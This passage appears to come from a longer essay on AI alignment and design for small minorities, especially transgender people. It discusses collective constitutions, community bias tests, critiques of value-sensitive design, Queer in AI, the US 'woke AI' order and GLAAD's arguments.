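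Personalisation also suits tiny groups in one respect, because it can learn from a single user, but it needs enough information about that user. The typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons and the typical Community Alignment participant made 67, which is more work than most people would do to set up a chatbot. A company might guess a new user's group from their name or way of writing instead of asking, and so repeat the mistakes of gender recognition.

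### Principles chosen by the public

Some developers replace many of the human ratings with written principles. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles called a constitution. It then compares pairs of replies by the same principles to produce the preference data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than it can examine thousands of choices by online workers.

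Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public to write the list of principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They couldn't match by race because the survey company didn't track it. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, hateful remarks and others they considered unsuitable.

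The researchers didn't simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and each statement's score was

P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2).

This scoring is meant to prevent a large group from outvoting a smaller one. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which gave the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. To reach that score, a statement that both groups supported equally needed about 85% agreement in each.

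Such a rule protects the groups that the software finds, and non-binary people are too few to form one. The smaller opinion group had 386 members. If five were non-binary and opposed a statement that everyone else supported, agreement in that group would still be 98.7%. Non-binary people would also struggle to get a principle adopted. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed that a chatbot should use the pronouns people give, the score would be 0.57 and the principle would be left out. A third opinion group would make adoption harder still, because 85% agreement in each of three groups would give a score of only 0.61.

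*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection holds for the smallest groups, but the high threshold makes the process closer to rule by consensus. A majority can't easily impose a principle that a large minority rejects, even one that would protect a small minority. The constitution may therefore contain nothing specific on disputed subjects, leaving the model to rely on its general principles and whatever it learned earlier.

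Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions in a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain the answer. The two did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, so public input didn't measurably reduce quality or safety. On contentious topics, the first model more often reframed the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

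The lower bias is encouraging, but it is hard to trace to particular principles. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. It also cites Kundu and colleagues, who found that general principles make a model fairly harmless but specific ones give finer control. A public vote would probably approve a general principle such as "respect everyone", but changing the model's behaviour might take a specific one such as "use the pronouns people give".

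### Tests and texts from the community

A group too small to influence a vote or a pool of ratings can still write a test for bias. Virginia Felkner and colleagues created one such test, WinoQueer, in 2023, basing its demeaning statements on a survey in which LGBTQ+ people described harmful stereotypes about themselves. They found considerable bias in widely used models and reduced it somewhat by training models further on text by or about LGBTQ+ people. Social media posts by members of the community worked better than news articles about it, which is consistent with the worry that quality filters do harm when they favour news reports over first-person writing.

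The test's average can still mislead, as it did in the slang experiment by Veloso and colleagues, so developers need to report results for each identity separately. The survey the test is based on also needs enough transgender and non-binary respondents to include the stereotypes they face.

Hirsch and colleagues used a similar approach for their tests of implicit bias. Members of the research team drew up a list of prejudices in consultation with transgender people, took clearly positive and negative words from it and sorted them into eight categories, with 30 words in each. When a model has attached each word to "transgender" or "cisgender", its bias score for a category is

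(share of "transgender" words that are negative) + (share of "cisgender" words that are positive) − 1.

If a model divides five negative and five positive words between "transgender" and "cisgender", and assigns four of the negative words to "transgender" and four of the positive words to "cisgender", its bias score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means no bias. The method doesn't need thousands of transgender raters, because a few people who know the prejudices well can supply enough words to test any number of models.

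Community tests therefore suit tiny groups, although a handful of people will not think of everything. The tests also find problems without fixing them. As with the hospital's test records, the community must keep some statements private and replace them regularly, and someone must pay its members for that work.

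## Whose values count

When members of a community write their own test for bias, it is clear whose values the test reflects. Value-sensitive design (VSD) leaves more of that choice to the designer. A team starts by listing everyone a technology affects, a list that can be very long, and then has to decide whom to interview and whose objections to act on. The team can therefore follow the method carefully and still build for the wrong people.

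### The prison owner and the alien legislator

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, look for cases in which the definition of a stakeholder in value-sensitive design (VSD) gives an absurd answer. They take VSD to hold that designers should value the perspectives of all direct and indirect stakeholders, and nobody else's. They imagine judges basing sentences on software like COMPAS, which estimates the risk of reoffending.

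Judges are stakeholders because they use the software. The owner of a for-profit prison is also a stakeholder, because if the software overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and the owner earns more money. VSD therefore implies that designers should value the owner's perspective, which Ajmani and colleagues consider absurd because putting profit first has done a lot of harm in prisons. They object that VSD gives designers no reason not to invite the owner, even though they don't expect any designer to do so.

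They also argue that the definition leaves out people it should include. A legislator who votes on sentencing software may never use it or feel its effects. Voters might punish the legislator if the software works badly, but that wouldn't apply to someone with a seat for life. The legislator might also stand trial one day, but if that possibility makes someone a stakeholder, then everyone in the country is one, and a corrupt legislator is a more central stakeholder than an honest one.

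Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" to remove these complications. The people of Earth have legitimately elected this being, which lives light years away and doesn't care what happens here. Nothing on Earth can affect the alien, so by VSD's definition it is not a stakeholder. Yet many people would say that designers should listen to a lawmaker the public has chosen.

A defender of VSD could accept the first result. Valuing the prison owner's perspective might only mean finding out what it is, without giving weight to what the owner wants, and a team that did so would learn who profits from the software's mistakes. VSD practitioners try to narrow the list to "key" stakeholders, whom the technology affects significantly, but that would still include the owner.

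The defender could also say that a legislator matters as a source of law, which limits every design, rather than as a stakeholder. TSA had to follow the president's order on sex markers whatever its designers had learned from travellers. This reply seems right, but it means that the people a team lists as stakeholders may not decide what the team builds.

### Legitimacy, power and urgency

Ajmani and colleagues try to repair the stakeholder concept by drawing on management research, where it originated. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed that stakeholders differ in legitimacy, power and urgency, and have at least one of the three. Those with only urgency, such as a researcher with a deadline, are "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" and should not get priority.

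Ajmani and colleagues test only legitimacy. They count people as legitimate stakeholders if the technology has a moral or contractual obligation to them. The prison owner fails this test because the owner is not paying for the software, which has no obligation to the owner beyond those it has to everybody. They say the alien passes because the people elected it to make policy.

The second result doesn't follow from their definition. Winning an election gives the alien authority over the software, but it doesn't show that the software owes the alien anything. By the stated test, the alien should fail just as it did under VSD. One could add that designers have a duty to respect lawful authority, but this would be a new premise.

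The first result is also less secure than it looks. If the prison company bought the software for the courts, the contract would make its owner a legitimate stakeholder, even though the owner would still have the same interest in full cells. The argument also depends on the assumption that nobody owes the owner special consideration. Most people will share that assumption, but someone who didn't would learn nothing from the test.

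Adding power and urgency as criteria would make the problem worse. A prison company with political influence has power, so it could count as a stakeholder again. At the Detroit checkpoint, Sasha Costanza-Chock had a legitimate and urgent claim but hardly any power. A ranking that gives weight to power will tend to put marginalised people near the bottom, since a lack of power is a large part of what makes them marginalised.

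The other fix Ajmani and colleagues propose is to add a theory that ranks stakeholders. They choose Critical Race Theory, which, in the version used in human-computer interaction, requires researchers to prioritise systematically marginalised people. Under this theory, if a previously convicted person from a racial minority disagrees with the prison owner, designers should side with the previously convicted person. This settles the disagreement and makes the moral commitment explicit, so readers can dispute it.

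### Lists, surveys and ethical theories

Critics said long before 2026 that VSD needs a moral commitment of this kind. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits. Like van de Poel, she holds that asking people what they value can't show what they ought to value, so VSD can't distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren likewise argue that designers should pair VSD with an explicit ethical theory.

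This argument could help or harm a minority. A theory that gives everyone a claim to respect could protect transgender users from a hostile majority, but a designer whose theory gives no weight to gender identity could use the argument to dismiss what those users say as a mere wish.

Other critics think VSD already assumes too much. Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) summarise two of these critiques in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*. Le Dantec and colleagues argued from three case studies that a fixed list of values makes designers miss values specific to a setting. They proposed starting with fieldwork and defining the values afterwards. Alan Borning, a co-founder of the VSD laboratory, and Michael Muller objected to the method's emphasis on universal values and to researchers' authority to decide what matters. They wanted designers to acknowledge cultural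 differences, give participants more say and state their own judgements openly.

Alsheikh and colleagues studied long-distance relationships among Arabic-speaking couples and found that what privacy, trust and intimacy meant depended heavily on the couples' culture. A designer could tick "privacy" on VSD's list of values and still misunderstand what these couples wanted to keep private.

VSD can meet Le Dantec's objection fairly easily, since Friedman and Hendry allow a project to start with any kind of investigation. Satisfying both him and Manders-Huits is harder, because more fieldwork produces more statements about what people value, and she would still ask why designers should act on any of them.

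A sensible compromise is to use fieldwork to find out what is at stake and a theory to decide between conflicting claims. The choice of theory then matters a great deal. Conwill and colleagues chose Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine about human dignity and the common good. They described seven features of existing social media that uphold its principles. The 24 technology researchers and practitioners they interviewed generally agreed that the features embodied the intended virtues.

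That study shows that designers can derive particular features from a moral tradition, but it can't show which tradition to start from. Catholic Social Teaching and Critical Race Theory might both put a poor defendant ahead of a prison owner's profits and still differ on what a form should record as a person's gender.

### Communities that lead

Costanza-Chock's framework, design justice, looks at how a design distributes benefits and burdens between groups, and would have the communities concerned lead the work instead of only advising on it. One reason is that designers tend to picture users like themselves. Costanza-Chock, quoted in *Build for Everyone* (2026), a report by the American LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD, says that in the United States this imagined user is usually a white, straight, cisgender man with a college education, a smartphone and broadband. Interviewing more people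 helps less if the same designers interpret the answers.

A team led by transgender travellers would probably have noticed the problem with the scanner's two buttons immediately. It would still have needed experts on weapons, and it might have missed problems faced by travellers with artificial limbs. Design justice offers the clearest guidance when one group bears most of the harm, because if several groups share it, somebody has to decide which of them is "the community".

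Participation can also exploit people. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's time and knowledge and takes credit for consulting them, without giving them real influence. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, give the example of Kenyan workers who helped to make ChatGPT less toxic. The work exposed them to descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse without enough mental health support, and others decided what the model was for.

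Ovalle and colleagues also question whether marginalised communities should work at all with companies that put profit before those communities' safety. A community that refuses avoids lending the company credibility, but the company may still release the product without anyone from the community having seen it first.

Often a community is not invited to help design a product, or the product already exists. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) discusses software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, partly from details such as whether they have experienced sexual assault. The software grew out of older record-keeping systems, so designers never had the chance to build values into it from the start. A doctor may trust the score over a patient who is telling the truth.

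Pozzi and Tacq want VSD to be useful to people outside the company, such as patient activists. Their model is Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Workers can use it to read other workers' reviews before accepting a task, which helps them avoid bad tasks, and to contact one another. It can't give them a minimum wage, which would take action by Amazon or a legislature.

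### Queer in AI

The best-documented example of a community organising for itself in this field is Queer in AI, a volunteer group that began with an informal meeting at a machine learning conference in 2017. By 2023 it had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. It had a president and officers for its first two years, then dropped these roles, partly because no small group could represent such a varied community. Members now organise mostly in public channels on Slack, a messaging service, and anyone who joins can take part.

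The group had given nearly $128,000 to 160 people applying to graduate school, which can easily cost over $1,000 in fees and tests. It does not try to judge who deserves help. Of the 46 recipients who answered a survey, 40% said the money had kept them from skipping groceries or bills, and recipients typically applied to about six more programmes because of it.

A transgender researcher's older papers may carry a former name, so any citation of them can reveal that the author is transgender. Queer in AI and a separate working group helped persuade most AI conferences and publishers to let authors change their names on published work. Queer in AI members also wrote software that checks a paper's references against online databases and flags any author list that doesn't match. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs major conferences on language technology, built this tool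 into its system for final submissions. The tool also catches ordinary mistakes, so it helps authors who have never changed their names.

The group has had less success with its guide to running conferences. Members wrote it after registration forms required legal names and chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian". They admit that few conferences have adopted it.

Ovalle and colleagues, who help organise the group, acknowledge its other weaknesses. Experienced organisers hold considerable power even without titles, and newcomers can find it hard to see how the group makes decisions. Everything is in English, and meetings tend to suit American and European time zones. Volunteers need another source of income, and some have described exhaustion and anxiety. The aid programme pays fees to rich universities and testing companies whose practices the group opposes.

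The group's most awkward problem is that it depends on technology companies for most of its budget, so it can't be completely independent of them. About 81% of its income in 2022 came from corporate sponsors, which get access to members' CVs and a place to recruit at events. The group has turned some sponsors down. In 2021 it dropped Google in a joint decision with Black in AI, a similar organisation, at a cost of $20,000 a year.

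The organisers wrote the case study themselves, so the most reliable evidence is what outsiders can check, such as the name-change policies and the software. These are real achievements, and they seem to have depended on a few people with direct experience of a problem. But these achievements mainly affect who can work in AI research and under what name, and they don't show that the models themselves treat queer people any better.

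Queer in AI also shows a limit of community leadership. In 2022 the organisers of a conference in Abu Dhabi sought its approval for their safety measures. The group refused, partly because it did not want to speak for all queer people. The refusal was principled, but a company that wants to know what "the community" thinks will then ask someone else who is willing to answer.

### The order against "woke AI"

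Giving priority to marginalised people is politically contested. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the language models that the US government buys. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he said the same day that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), argues more carefully that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to get information, that building a social agenda into a model makes its answers less accurate, and that the government should not pay for such models. Its main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says includes building in concepts such as critical race theory and "transgenderism". By that definition, the theory that Ajmani and colleagues use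 to rank stakeholders would be a source of bias.

The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The images were plainly inaccurate, and people who don't share the order's politics can also object to them. The third model's answer was a moral judgement rather than a factual mistake, so more accurate facts would not have corrected it. It was a silly judgement, and many transgender people would presumably reject it too.

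Federal agencies may now buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo telling agencies how to apply these principles. According to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contracts must require vendors to disclose certain information, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a problem. The memo expires in December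 2027.

Agencies spent much of 2026 putting this into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that drew objections from Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others, partly over its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the rule on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

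It is unclear how the order applies to a model with a rule to use the pronouns people ask for. An agency might regard that rule as an ideological judgement. But the order also instructs OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which suggests a company could keep the rule if it published it. A cautious company might still drop the rule, because a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles must also pay for removing its model.

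Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strong or too weak. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that it will promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies will have to adopt the government's definitions of truth and neutrality. Supporters can reply that any customer may choose what to buy, and that the order says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately. This is less convincing if companies sell everyone the same model. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts.

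The disclosure requirement deserves more support than the order's opponents are likely to give it. People who fear that a chatbot is promoting ideas about gender would want to read its instructions, as would people who fear that it is erasing transgender people.

### Records that follow biological sex

People who think official records should follow biological sex also appeal to accuracy. They hold that sex is a physical fact that doesn't change with how someone identifies, and that medicine, crime statistics and single-sex services depend on recording it correctly. They therefore consider a record false if it lists a transgender woman as female. If software writes "she" for a transgender woman in the notes of a doctor who shares this view, it makes the doctor appear to assert something the doctor believes is untrue. Trump's separate order on sex markers rests on a similar view.

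Someone who thinks records should follow gender identity would answer that the entry is accurate, because "female" there describes who the person is. A transgender woman may also need documents that match her appearance so she doesn't have to explain her history to every official.

Separate fields for sex and gender identity, as in the hospital example, settle only part of this dispute. A passport usually has room for just one, and the sides will still disagree about which it should show.

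### GLAAD's case against neutrality

GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes in *Build for Everyone* that "neutrality is no longer an option." GLAAD argues that responsible AI requires safety, privacy and inclusion for LGBTQ people, and that a developer who treats their rights as one side of a controversy has already made a harmful choice.

Its main example is Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta announced that its AI would be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". GLAAD then asked the model about "unwanted same-sex attraction", and it listed conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, among approaches that some people explore. GLAAD points out that all major American medical and mental health organisations condemn the practice, and says that following medical consensus and international human rights standards is a matter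 of accuracy rather than politics.

The federal order's supporters say much the same about their own position. On conversion therapy, the two sides' principles might lead to the same answer, because a model that mentions the practice without the evidence against it is not "truth-seeking" either. Medical consensus is less help in deciding whether a clerk should have to use someone's pronouns. GLAAD can still appeal to human rights there, but it then has to defend a moral claim, and calling that claim accurate won't persuade anyone who disagrees.

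GLAAD also cares about bodily facts. It cites Oxford researchers who warn that a model rigidly associating "woman" with "uterus" could give bad advice to a transgender woman, or to a cisgender woman who has had a hysterectomy. Someone who wants records to follow biological sex could accept that warning without changing their mind about pronouns.

GLAAD recommends, among other things, that companies include accurate material about LGBTQ people in training data, test AI agents for discrimination before release and never guess users' identities. GLAAD also recommends that they consult outside experts early and pay them fairly, which would address part of Sloane's concern. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) notes that the problems GLAAD describes also affect other minorities and groups out of political favour. Since governments change, almost any group might one day want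 these protections.

Some of GLAAD's arguments are weaker than its recommendations. It says that if AI fails LGBTQ people, it fails everyone, and that inclusive products are good business because more than 20% of Generation Z is LGBTQ. But people who use "xe" are a tiny fraction of that 20%, so the business case is weakest for the people software serves worst. Helping them can also make software worse for other users, as when Ovalle and colleagues' new tokens for "xe" made a small model worse at handling "he".

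GLAAD also relies partly on 2024 tests of models that are now very old, including one in which Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people roughly 70% of the time. It argues that outsiders can't tell whether companies have fixed such problems, because companies disclose so little about training. But outsiders can test the answers without seeing the training data, and models have improved greatly on some of the pronoun tests.

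### When two groups want opposite things

In some conflicts, no design can satisfy both sides. Giggle, the app that blocked Roxanne Tickle, was for women. Suppose some users want a space only for people recorded as female at birth, perhaps because they have experienced violence from men, and transgender women want to join as women. Letting each user filter out transgender members would require the app to record who is transgender, and would still give neither group what it wants.

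| Approach | What it can say | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| VSD | Both groups are stakeholders, so find out their reasons and look for a design that meets them | What to do when there is no such design |
| Legitimacy | Follow the rules made by people with lawful authority | Whether those rules are fair |
| An explicit ethical theory | Which claim is stronger, and why | Why people who reject the theory should accept the answer |
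| Design justice | The people most affected should lead | Which group that is, since both may see themselves as vulnerable |
| The US order's principles | Get the facts right and disclose any ideological judgement | Whom to admit, since either rule takes a side |
| GLAAD's framework | Treat LGBTQ inclusion as a requirement | How to answer women who say that their own rights require a separate space |

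Only an ethical theory and GLAAD's framework come close to settling which side to favour, and they do so by relying on a moral view that the other side may not share. The other approaches are more useful for working out how to proceed. For example, a team that asks for people's reasons may discover that some users mainly fear harassment, which better moderation could reduce without excluding anybody. But if those users want the separate space for its own sake, the company has to choose a side, within the limits of the law.

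A majority vote would not be a fair way to choose either. Transgender women would lose almost any vote among the app's users if most of the others opposed them. Always siding with the smaller group would be no better, since a small group can also be wrong. The company can, however, give reasons for its decision, so that the people who lose can challenge them in public or in court.

It also matters whether people can go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a private app's rule may be able to find or start another app, though this helps little if every app excludes them. Nobody can choose a different government to issue their passport, and a hospital patient has little choice about the software that writes their notes. Even chatbots offer less choice than they seem to, because a few companies' models power thousands of other products, as GLAAD observes. In these cases, the people disadvantaged by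 a rule need, at a minimum, to be able to see it, correct the facts recorded about them and appeal to someone with the power to change the decision.
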